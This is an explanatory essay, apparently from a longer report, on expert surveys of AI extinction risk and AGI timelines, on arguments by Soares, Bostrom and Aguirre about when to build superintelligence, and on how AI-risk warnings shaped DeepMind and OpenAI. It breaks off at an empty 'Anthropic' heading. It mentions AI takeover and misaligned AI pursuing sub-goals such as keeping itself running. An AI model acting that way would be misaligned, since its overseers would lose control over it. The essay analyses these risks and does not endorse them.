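In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in AI safety and existential risk surveyed attendees, 59 of whom agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, with a mean of 34% and a range of 5% to 95%. The question covered every cause, including nuclear war, so these figures are not directly comparable with AI Impacts'. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people, including physical work. The median date for an even chance of AGI was 2033. This is much earlier than either date from AI Impacts' 2023 round, although more than two years of rapid progress separate the surveys.

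People who think AI is harmless or AGI is remote rarely become leaders in AI safety, so the sample was bound to lean towards early dates for AGI and high estimates of risk. One critic guessed that the people invited represented only about 30% of thinking in the field. Interest in the subject can produce high estimates even in people with no professional commitment to it. Before an event about AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean probability of 50.5% for extinction or severe disempowerment from AI, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The questionnaire added the word "unimpeded", which may have raised the figure.

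Among the 59 leaders, those who expected AGI sooner had a slight tendency to see more danger. The correlation between date and risk was −0.25, so differences in their dates account for about 6% of the variation in their risk estimates. Even at the centre of the safety community, a person's view of one premise, when AGI will arrive, only weakly predicts how much danger they see.

A survey by Severin Field allows a comparison between safety researchers and others who answered the same questions. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, emailed 1,090 people, most of them authors of papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and got 111 responses. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe.) Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Respondents rated statements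 from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement, and the groups averaged as follows:

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning paradigms can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
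| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should consider catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

On the first five statements, academics and people in industry give similar answers, and safety researchers differ noticeably from both. If the people building AI and the people warning about it shared a worldview that others lacked, one would expect the industry column to resemble the safety column, and it mostly doesn't. However, "industry" here means engineers and researchers at companies in general, and few of them may have had any connection with a frontier lab.

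The averages in the safety column also come from very few people. Safety researchers made up 9.3% of the sample, which would be about ten people if all 111 respondents stated their occupation. There were probably only seven, because every average in the column is a whole number of sevenths (3.57 is 25 divided by 7, for example). If one of those seven had answered 2 instead of 5, the group's average would have fallen by 0.43. Most of them also came from a single programme, the ERA:AI fellowship in Cambridge, where Field was based. The gaps on turning AI off and on catastrophic risks are so wide that a larger sample would probably confirm them, but the exact averages are unreliable.

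The whole sample gives firmer evidence of how far safety ideas have spread. Field found that 63% of respondents had either never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the term. This is the prediction that advanced AIs with all sorts of goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as keeping themselves running, and it is one of the main reasons safety researchers give for expecting trouble. The least familiar respondents were also the least worried. Field takes this as a reason to explain the concepts better, but low concern may also explain the unfamiliarity, since people who find the subject unconvincing have little reason to read about it. Most of these experts had not absorbed the safety camp's ideas, including many who thought catastrophic risks deserved attention. Of all respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about such risks and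 43% agreed that the risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

In early 2024, an older survey by AE Studio, an organisation that pursues neglected approaches to alignment, was posted on LessWrong and a forum for effective altruists. About 125 alignment researchers responded, most of them under 30, from organisations that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* reports that they generally rejected the statement that advancing AI capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive, and the idea that nobody should do alignment research that might advance capabilities. Yet roughly two-thirds seemed to support pausing or slowing AI development.

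AE Studio suggests that these researchers think capabilities work is moving so fast that alignment research can add little to its speed, which would make the two answers consistent. Alternatively, the researchers may be reluctant to condemn the kind of work they do themselves, especially if a frontier lab pays for it. The answers show only what researchers believe about the overlap between safety and capabilities, and the actual overlap could be larger or smaller.

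The alignment researchers also wrongly predicted that their peers would see safety and capabilities work as incompatible and would expect AGI within five years. If they misjudge their own community on such basic questions, an insider's impression of what everybody thinks, such as Heninger's, needs checking against what individuals say about themselves.

### Agreement with the labs or with the field

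Safety researchers seem to differ from most of their profession on what AI will become. Besides Field's results, O'Donovan and colleagues cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind, by contrast, built their safety plan on the assumption that current methods will continue to drive progress. Both surveys predate the results of 2026, and some of the doubters may have changed their minds.

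Interviews suggest that frontier lab staff are closer to the safety researchers' view. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at frontier labs and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but the academics were more sceptical than the lab researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Field and colleagues had invited 182 people, found partly by searching for papers on self-improving AI and partly through contacts from a training programme for safety researchers. Researchers who had never thought much about self-improving AI were therefore unlikely to be included.

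Frontier lab employees have also endorsed much of the shared outlook. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support work on ways to slow automated AI development if that becomes necessary. The statement says that AI could help create "a dramatically better future", that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might exceed anyone's ability to control the resulting systems. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also signed. The signatures show that over a thousand lab employees endorse this combination of great hope, short timelines and fear of losing control. They can't show what share of lab staff hold these views, because a petition records only those who agree.

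The UCL team had expected the people closest to AI to be the most uncertain about it, as research on other technologies suggests. Tech Brew (2025) reported that the team thought its results supported the saying "distance lends enchantment" in AI too. The lab researchers in the interviews, however, were closer to frontier models than the academics and less sceptical of explosive growth. They may know something that outsiders don't, since labs test their models before releasing them. They also have careers, and often shares, that depend on AI being enormously important. Many safety researchers at universities and charities make similar forecasts without having shares to protect, which suggests that money is not the whole explanation, though their careers do depend on the danger being real.

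Safety researchers' forecasts resemble those of the labs, but much of the wider field shares their caution. Most safety researchers in Field's survey wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", so they accept it as a goal but reject the hurry. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 77% of respondents to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence's member survey put designing AI with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit ahead of pursuing AGI directly. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

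The people in Field's sample who wanted AGI soon complicate the shared-premises claim. They tended to agree that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, averaging 3.4, while those who never wanted AGI averaged 1.8. More generally, respondents who wanted AGI sooner were more likely to see AI as a controllable tool like other software. What they wanted to build bears little resemblance to what safety researchers fear. Accelerationists who expect a superintelligence to transform the world hold a different view, and a survey of conference authors may include very few of them.

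None of these surveys samples accelerationists as a group, or the executives who decide what frontier labs build. None puts the same questions at the same time to safety researchers, capabilities researchers at the frontier labs and AI researchers elsewhere, as a proper test of the shared-premises claim would. They record people's opinions but not where those opinions came from, so they can't show whether one camp got its beliefs from the other. Several include a question about whether AI will do more good than harm, but none includes one about whether a great future depends on building AGI or superintelligence.

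## The case that a good future needs superintelligence

The evidence that safety researchers think a great future depends on superintelligence comes from individuals' writing, most clearly a 2022 essay by Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger, *Superintelligent AI Is Necessary for an Amazing Future, but Far from Sufficient*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. Bensinger assembled the essay from a draft and some conversations, but the opinions and numbers are Soares's. Soares calls himself a transhumanist and "pro-singularity", and he worried that people who heard his warnings would think he opposed superintelligence. He also thinks that building it with anything like current methods would kill everyone.

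### Seven outcomes and four scenarios

Soares sorted possible futures into seven classes, according to what becomes of the part of the universe that humanity could ever reach.

| Outcome | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | The future achieves at least 95% of its potential value |
| Weak Utopia | It falls further short, but is at least as good as filling the reachable universe with glorious, merely human civilisations |
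| Pretty Good | Worse than that, but at least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 |
| Conscious Meh | Worse again, but no worse than an empty universe, and with a lot of conscious experience |
| Unconscious Meh | The same, but with little or no conscious experience |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty universe |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible |

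He then considered four scenarios. In the first, humans solve every problem involved in aiming superintelligence at what they would ideally want. In the second, humans continue forever without advanced AI or any radical boost to their intelligence. In the third, a random alien species arrives tomorrow with a superintelligence that serves the aliens' goals, and takes over. In the fourth, humans deploy a misaligned superintelligence.

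Soares gave his estimates as odds. For humans without superintelligence they run 1:5:7:5:14:1 from Strong Utopia down to Weak Dystopia, which makes 33 parts of about 3% each. For aliens they run 1:1:40:20:25:5. Misaligned AI gets 1:9 between Conscious and Unconscious Meh. Strong Dystopia gets roughly zero throughout. In percentages, with rounding:

| Outcome | Humans without superintelligence | Aliens with superintelligence | Misaligned AI |
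|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | 3% | 1% | about 0 |
| Weak Utopia | 15% | 1% | about 0 |
| Pretty Good | 21% | 43% | about 0 |
| Conscious Meh | 15% | 22% | 10% |
| Unconscious Meh | 42% | 27% | 90% |
| Weak Dystopia | 3% | 5% | about 0 |

Soares ranks aliens above misaligned AI because evolution shaped them as it shaped humans, so he expects their values to overlap with ours at least a little. He expects a misaligned AI to fill space with tiny, pointless structures that happen to satisfy whatever goal its training left it with, and he thinks it would probably not be conscious. He ranks humans with an aligned superintelligence far above all the others. He argues that working out what the future should look like is a subtle problem, and that humans, who can hold fewer than ten things in mind at once, will solve it much less well than a reliable superintelligence could.

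One reader objected that two of the scenarios were good and bad by definition. For example, humans who have solved every problem involved in getting what they would ideally want will get it. Another participant largely granted this and expected most people to agree about that scenario once they had agreed on what the words meant. The misaligned scenario is less a matter of definition, because an AI that fell only slightly short of what people wanted would also count as misaligned. Soares's 90% for a universe with almost no experience in it is therefore a real prediction. His comparison shows at most how much humanity would forgo by never having a superintelligence that turned out well, and can't show that building one is likely to go well.

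### How much depends on aliens

The low score for humans without superintelligence comes mostly from an assumption that the table does not show. Soares gives odds of 4 to 1 that such a humanity would eventually lose its part of the universe. He puts the chance of conquest by evolved aliens at 50%, the chance of conquest by a misaligned AI that aliens had built at 30%, and the chance that humans keep control at 20%. The table gives his expectations for aliens and for misaligned AI, so simple subtraction recovers what he expects if humans keep control. Writing *H* for their chance of reaching either kind of utopia:

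18.2% = (0.5 × 2.2%) + (0.3 × 0%) + (0.2 × *H*)

This makes *H* about 85%, with roughly 12% for Strong Utopia and 73% for Weak Utopia. Elsewhere in the essay, Soares directly gives odds of 10:50:2:5:5:1 for this case, which come to 14% and 68%, or 82% in all. The results differ slightly because Bensinger rounded the combined odds.

Soares estimates that humans who never build superintelligence have about an 82% chance of utopia if nobody conquers them. The risk of alien conquest alone lowers that to 18%. A reader who doubts that risk can accept the rest of his numbers and conclude that humanity would probably do very well without superintelligence.

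Soares expects aliens to exist partly because humans seem to have appeared early, perhaps within a billion years of when life first became feasible. If intelligent life were very rare, humans should have appeared at a random point in the universe's history, probably much later. If it is common, expansionist species will eventually take all the resources, leaving none for latecomers, so every species should find that it arrived early. Soares calls this weak to moderate evidence. He also expects the nearest aliens to be more than 100 million light-years away and imagines meeting them hundreds of millions or billions of years from now. On that timescale, it makes no difference whether humanity builds superintelligence this century or ten thousand years later.

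Without the aliens, the case rests on the gap between Weak Utopia and Strong Utopia. Soares's default guess is that giving up superintelligence would make the future "orders of magnitude worse" than one with a fully aligned superintelligence. His odds for humans who keep control don't support this as a claim about the average outcome. He gives them a 14% chance of achieving at least 95% of the future's potential value. Even if all the other outcomes were worth nothing, the average would be about 13% of that value, a loss of less than a factor of ten. (This ignores the 1% chance of Weak Dystopia.) With alien conquest included, the same calculation gives about 3%, which allows a much larger loss. He may instead have meant the typical outcome, since a Weak Utopia can fall far short of 95%. He warned that his numbers were off the cuff and probably inconsistent in places.

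In Soares's scenario without superintelligence, humans also never become radically more intelligent than they are now. He says the result of the comparison depends heavily on how much human enhancement that scenario allows. His argument is for much greater intelligence than humans have today, and AI is only one way to get it.

### Bostrom in 2003 and in 2026

Nick Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* also starts from how much the universe could hold. He estimated that nearby galaxies could support so many people that every second of delay in settling them forgoes at least a hundred trillion potential lives. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speeding up technological progress. Galaxies last for billions of years, so even a very long delay loses only a small fraction of those potential lives, whereas extinction loses all of them. By his estimate,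 cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

This reasoning counts people who may never exist. Bostrom acknowledged that someone who cares only about people already alive should want technology to arrive in time to help them, and he has now developed that argument in detail. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who must decide whether to have risky surgery, and he rejects the comparison between building superintelligence and playing Russian roulette. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will die too unless something changes.

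His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he supposes, medicine could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old's, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when:

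(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97%. That threshold depends heavily on those 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest tolerable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. Bostrom seems to have been unsure how firmly to state the overall conclusion. One version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* says it is "clear" that life expectancy is higher if superintelligence comes reasonably soon, while the version posted for forum readers says this is "plausible".

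One critic asked how a plan to kill 97% of people now so that the remaining 3% could live for 1,400 years would fare under the model. The average comes to 42 years, which is better than 40, so the plan passes, though most people would find it monstrous. A gamble that everyone shares is perhaps different from a massacre with known survivors, but the calculation is the same for both. It shows which choice raises average life expectancy, but not whether anyone has the right to make it for everybody else.

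### How long to wait

Launching now and never launching are not the only options, so Bostrom's next model lets safety research reduce the risk over time. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe from launching today and *r* the continuous rate at which research shrinks it (0.105 for a fall of 10% a year). Let *m*₀ be the present death rate of 1 in 40 a year and *m*₁ the death rate of 1 in 1,400 after a successful launch. The wait that gives living people the most expected years is:

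*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

If the formula gives a negative number, the best choice is to launch immediately. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait is 9.4 years, by which time the risk has dropped to about 19%. For any starting risk above 19%, the best time to launch is when the risk reaches about that level, because another year of research is then no longer worth another year of deaths. Starting from 99% lengthens the wait only to 15.9 years.

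The speed of safety research matters more than the starting risk. If research halves the risk every year, the optimal choice in the model is to wait until the risk is about 3%. If research reduces it by only 1% a year, the optimal choice is to launch at a risk of 69%, because waiting lowers the risk so little.

Bostrom then adds the assumption that people care less about years further in the future, so centuries of extra life count for less. With a discount rate of 3% a year, a starting risk of 95% and safety progress of 1% a year, the best delay in the tables of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* is 93 years. It falls to 44 years if life after superintelligence is twice as good. Someone who shares Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty of disaster, and who expects safety research to progress slowly, could therefore use Bostrom's method to defend a very long ban. Bostrom concludes that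 long waits are best only in a fairly narrow set of cases. His tables support this, but the people calling for a halt think the world is in one of those cases.

Bostrom's last group of models divides the time before wide deployment into two stages. Before AGI exists, researchers have to work on weaker systems and guess what will carry over. Once it exists, they can test AGI itself and use it to help with the research. Bostrom expects rapid progress in the first weeks or months of this second stage, somewhat slower gains for about a year, and diminishing returns after that. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth": a pause in the second stage would add the most safety per month of delay, and in several of his scenarios it is worth speeding up the first stage to get there sooner.

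A safety researcher could therefore support faster capabilities research on safety grounds. But the plan needs someone who can pause at the last stage, and Bostrom says the leading developer is only a few months ahead. If the pause doesn't happen, the faster research will have brought the danger forward without any benefit. He also lists many ways a badly run pause could backfire, such as work moving to military projects, or better chips accumulating and causing a sudden jump when the pause ends. He says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

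### Deaths from delay

The argument that people will die if superintelligence is delayed is strongest for those who have little time left. Bostrom thinks the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose, so they should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore set an earlier launch date.

If seventy years or so is a full life, and a person who has had it loses little by dying, then the best date to launch superintelligence is considerably later, because the young have most to lose from a failed launch. Bostrom suspects that the intuition that seventy years is enough comes from the miseries of old age, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.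 They valued their lives highly even in poor health, which is some evidence that long lives remain worth extending.

Bostrom also notes that the argument from deaths would be much weaker if people became confident that medicine would soon cut age-related decline by 90% without AGI. Waiting 50 years might then make sense, because most people now alive would still be there to benefit. He does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, and readers reasonably complained about this, given how carefully he treats the other variables.

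### The danger of standing still

Another argument for superintelligence concerns disasters that would kill everyone together, unlike the ordinary causes that kill Bostrom's patient. In a 2020 paper on growth and existential risk, Leopold Aschenbrenner suggested that humanity is in a "time of perils", able to build doomsday weapons but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protection from them. Faster growth might raise the danger for a while and still improve the odds of survival, because humanity would get through the dangerous period sooner.

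In 2021, Binder applied a related idea to AI in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*. Superintelligence could help to defend against bioweapons, nuclear weapons and hostile AI, so the world stays exposed to these threats while it waits. As Bostrom summarises the result, the best time to launch is when the proportional rate of safety improvement has fallen to the level of the background risk. For example, if other catastrophes have a 0.1% chance each year of ending humanity's future, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as it increases the chance of a successful launch by more than a thousandth of its current value.

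Binder's rule can give very different answers from Bostrom's formula. The table below again starts with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year. The first row uses Bostrom's death rate, and the other two apply Binder's rule to invented background risks.

| What each year of delay costs | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% of living people die | 9 years | 19% |
| A 1% chance that another catastrophe ends humanity's future | 17 years | 9% |
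| A 0.1% chance of the same | 38 years | 1% |

A person who worries about humanity's whole future and thinks the other dangers are fairly small should therefore be much more patient than one who worries about people dying now. The stagnation argument is a good reason to want superintelligence eventually, but it justifies hurrying only if the risk from everything else is high. Soares's alien scenario hardly strengthens the case for hurrying, because even an 80% chance of conquest, spread over 100 million years, adds almost nothing to the risk in any one year.

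Aschenbrenner's argument was also about economic growth in general, and growth does not have to come from superintelligence. AI may itself be one of the dangers. Bostrom thinks that if systems close to AGI change the death rate quickly, they are more likely to raise it than lower it, perhaps through new bioweapons, swarms of drones or a major war. In his model, that is a reason to keep the final pause short. Capabilities research would then have created part of the danger that makes pausing risky.

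### Working on the problems directly

Heninger's suggestion that people could work directly on long lives and cheap energy applies to space travel too. Cancer vaccines, reactors and rockets all improved before anyone had a general-purpose AI, and a person can spend a career on one of them without betting on alignment. Soares could answer that direct work is slower, since he says that humans without superintelligence would have to do what a superintelligence would have done "but the long way". Heninger's suggestion is more convincing for problems that people already know how to approach than for ageing, where it's not obvious that direct work would produce results within the lifetime of people now alive.

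Anthony Aguirre argues that AI can supply most of the speed without the danger. He is a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2025 statement against superintelligence. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) describes AGI as combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Aguirre would allow AI with one of these properties, allow two with much more care, and forbid all three together at or above the level of the best humans. A narrow system that predicts how proteins fold would be fine, and so might a highly intelligent general adviser that cannot act by itself. He calls the systems he would allow "Tool AI".

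Aguirre proposes enforcing the limit with caps on computing power, starting at 10²⁷ operations for the total that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. Developers of systems with all three properties would also be liable for any harm, even if they had not been careless. He thinks humanity "may lose surprisingly little" this way. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-folding system, used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing that went into GPT-4. In his view, medicine and physics need better instruments more than they need replacements for the scientists they already have.

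This is the most practical alternative to superintelligence in the debate, and Aguirre acknowledges its weak points. Pushing hard on one of the three properties tends to increase the others, and it may be difficult to build a very capable general system that nobody can easily make autonomous. Cheaper chips will make the caps harder to maintain. His claim that little would be lost is also weaker than it was in March 2025, because AI has since produced mathematical breakthroughs that few people expected so soon. These breakthroughs suggest that more general and capable systems could contribute a lot to science, but also that much can be gained from systems well short of superintelligence.

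Other critics doubt that the promised benefits are close enough to plan around. *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) addresses the argument that it is worth temporarily worsening climate change to develop a superintelligence that will fix it. It examines what superintelligence is supposed to be and whether it could deliver what its supporters expect, and concludes that there isn't good enough reason to think a system able to solve major human problems is near. Doubts about timing have become harder to sustain since 2025, at least for scientific problems, but they remain strong for climate change because many of the obstacles are political. None of this counts against Soares's claim that an aligned superintelligence would be enormously valuable whenever it came.

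### What alignment would leave undone

Even an AI that does what its makers want may not produce a good future. Aguirre points out that it could concentrate power in a few companies, put most people out of work, or provoke a war with a country that feared being left behind. These risks depend on whom the AI serves. Soares's best scenario assumes them away by supposing that humans have already solved the problem of aiming superintelligence at what "we" would ideally want. One reader of his essay asked whose ideals those were, and the reply was that everyone's should count equally. That principle is attractive, but it doesn't explain why the company or government that owned the machine would follow it.

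The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* that even well-intentioned owners would find it hard to give a superintelligence sensible instructions, whether or not it wanted to follow them. Ants that somehow gained control of human civilisation might ask for sugar and dry soil, but they couldn't ask for a vaccine against a fungus because they have no idea what a vaccine is. People might ask a superintelligence for equally small things, or for things whose consequences they did not understand.

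In the essays of *Better Futures* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill distinguishes preventing extinction or an AI takeover from making the future great. Humanity could survive, keep control of its machines and still end up with a mediocre future. Soares's classes allow for this too, since "Pretty Good" falls far below either utopia. For both writers, people who solved alignment would still have to work out what to do with a superintelligence.

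### Someday, but not now

Three years after his essay with Bensinger, Soares published the book that calls for a worldwide ban on advanced AI development, but he still wanted humanity to build superintelligence eventually. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, part of the book's online supplement, he and Yudkowsky write that they would consider it "a great tragedy if humanity never created smarter-than-human minds". They think humanity can take the time to do the job properly without giving up the benefits for good, and that it will get no benefits at all if it rushes.

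Some argue that delaying superintelligence would let people die whom it could have saved. Yudkowsky and Soares mainly answer that a rushed superintelligence would kill those same people. This answer works only if disaster is very likely. If the risk were 10%, a dying person who cared only about their own survival would still be better off with an early launch. Yudkowsky and Soares also answer that the sick can turn to ordinary medical research, narrow AI and the preservation of their brains after death. They add that nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they want to risk their families' lives for a possible cure.

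Nobody has ever revived a person from a preserved brain, so brain preservation is an odd thing to rely on. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that an AI capable of granting immortality could almost certainly revive one. A patient who takes their advice is betting that medicine will become extraordinarily powerful, perhaps because someone builds the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Soares want to postpone. In replying to the accelerationists, they thus draw on much the same hope about what superintelligence could do.

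Aguirre is less committed to that goal. He thinks people may eventually choose to build more powerful and independent systems, but only once they understand them much better and only if humanity as a whole decides to. He would also be content if they never did.

Bostrom notes that the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares propose has no end date, although they seem to want superintelligence after some very long delay and suggest using genetically engineered geniuses to guide the transition. He worries that a temporary ban could become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Each generation of officials could find good reasons to leave the launch to the next. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably accept that danger because an overly long delay, unlike extinction, can be ended. But they give no test for when the work on alignment is finished, and supporters and opponents of the ban will disagree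 about whether it is.

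## How warnings about AI led people to found, fund and join AI companies

Several people who took warnings like Yudkowsky's seriously in the 2010s started building advanced AI at once, so that the right people would develop it first.

A warning about AGI is also a forecast that it may be coming. The race argument can lead people who believe the forecast, and fear the outcome, to conclude that they should build AGI themselves. They then need money and staff, and the easiest people to recruit are those the same warnings have already persuaded. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all followed some version of these steps, though fear played a much smaller part at DeepMind than at the other two.

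### DeepMind

Before founding DeepMind, Shane Legg posted on Yudkowsky's SL4 list and completed a thesis on superintelligent machines in 2008, as the philosopher Émile Torres points out in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*. Legg founded the company with Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010. A year later he said in a LessWrong interview that AI was his "number 1 risk for this century", with engineered pathogens a close second. He put the chance of human extinction within about a year of human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%" and doubted that anyone had a good estimate.

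The interviewer also asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI safe before trying to create AGI. Legg argued that people can't make something safe without some idea of how it will work, and that abstract analysis would remain shaky until they understood AGI more concretely. This argument gives careful people a reason to do the research but, unlike the race argument, no reason to hurry. Legg also worried that concern about AI could backfire. He thought that by the time mainstream researchers took the danger seriously, companies or governments might be panicking in secret and starting an arms race.

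DeepMind met its first big investor, Peter Thiel, through Yudkowsky's circle. Hassabis and Legg spoke at the 2010 Singularity Summit, part of a conference series that Yudkowsky had co-founded with Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to *DeepMind and Google*, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get an invitation because he wanted one minute with Thiel. Yudkowsky introduced the two founders to Thiel, according to the newsletter Millicosm's *Book Review* of *The Infinity Machine*, Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of the company. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* credits Yudkowsky only with "a role" in the introduction. Thiel offered to invest $1.85 million.

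Thiel does not seem to have invested out of fear. LessWrong's *Book review* of Mallaby reports that he was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because it was a contrarian bet, and that by late 2012 he found it too expensive and too mainstream to invest more. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is a better example of an investor moved by warnings, since Yudkowsky's blog posts had convinced him that AGI could threaten humanity's existence. But Tallinn's fund missed the first round and ended up with about 1% of DeepMind.

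The main help DeepMind got from people worried about AI was therefore an introduction to an investor. Torres argues that without the Singularity Summit the company might not have got started, "or at least not when it did". The weaker claim, that it would have started later, is more plausible, because a founder prepared to spend a year arranging one conversation would probably have found another investor eventually.

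### OpenAI

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders feared what the two companies might do. That August, Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's new book *Superintelligence* on Twitter and warned that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised the book on his blog in early 2015. He also wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". A commenter on LessWrong's *OpenAI Email Archives* says both men met Bostrom at least once that year. Yudkowsky may have influenced them indirectly, since Goertzel thinks every idea in Bostrom's book had appeared earlier in Yudkowsky's writing.

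On 25 May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that he had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had decided the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" in the email, which is now among the trial exhibits in The Tech Emails Files. A month later he proposed a mission "to create the first general AI", with safety as "a first-class requirement". He also advised waiting until the project was under way before releasing a letter on AI regulation.

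Altman set out the race argument in a few sentences in his first email, but didn't mention how Google might react to a new rival. The emails from the next few months show how quickly the rivalry raised the cost of competing. In November, Musk said that announcing $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors didn't. On 11 December, the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to his new staff, and asked Musk whether he could raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. In February 2016, Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

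OpenAI's founders wrote in their opening statement in December 2015 that the possible benefits of human-level AI were hard to fathom, and that the damage it could do "if built or used incorrectly" was equally hard to imagine. They planned to share their research widely so that no single company would control AI. Three weeks later, a correspondent whose name is blacked out in the released emails warned Musk that this could make things worse. The correspondent pointed him to a post in which Scott Alexander argued that if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, open research might help an unscrupulous group with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, replied that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, but that openness was certainly right in the short term because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed, and they adjusted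 their plans for publishing but continued building AI.

Donors who were worried about AI supplied a large share of OpenAI's early money. Musk gave $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI reported raising less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from others, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). In 2017 Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, granted OpenAI $30 million over three years. It expected most of the benefit to come from a partnership that would let it influence OpenAI's approach to safety, and its director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board. Musk and Open Philanthropy together provided about half of the roughly $135 million that OpenAI raised as a charity, if that total includes the whole grant.

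That was far too little to keep up with Google. In December 2018, after leaving the board, Musk put OpenAI's chance of staying relevant at zero and wrote that humanity's future was "in the hands of Demis". He told his former colleagues that they needed billions of dollars a year immediately or should give up. OpenAI set up a for-profit arm in 2019 and raised $1 billion from Microsoft.

Musk later sued, accusing Altman of turning a charity into a business without his knowledge. In its defence, OpenAI published emails, including one from November 2015 in which Musk suggested a standard company with a nonprofit alongside it. In May 2026 a jury found that he had sued too late. The jurors did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*), so the verdict doesn't settle whether OpenAI abandoned its founding purpose. But the case made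 much of the founders' private reasoning public.

In a 2023 tweet, Altman said that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said Yudkowsky had got many people in the field interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been "critical in the decision to start openai". Altman added that Yudkowsky might one day deserve the Nobel Peace Prize for this.

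Altman had a motive to say so, because he runs a company that Yudkowsky wants governments to shut down, and even Torres thinks Altman was partly trolling. Altman should know why he started OpenAI, though his emails to Musk in May and June 2015 mention Google and not Yudkowsky. He is not especially well placed to rank everyone who has sped up AI. Being "interested in AGI" is also different from being afraid of it. Yudkowsky promoted AGI in his early writing as well as warning about it, and Altman's remark does not separate the effects of the two.

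### Anthropic

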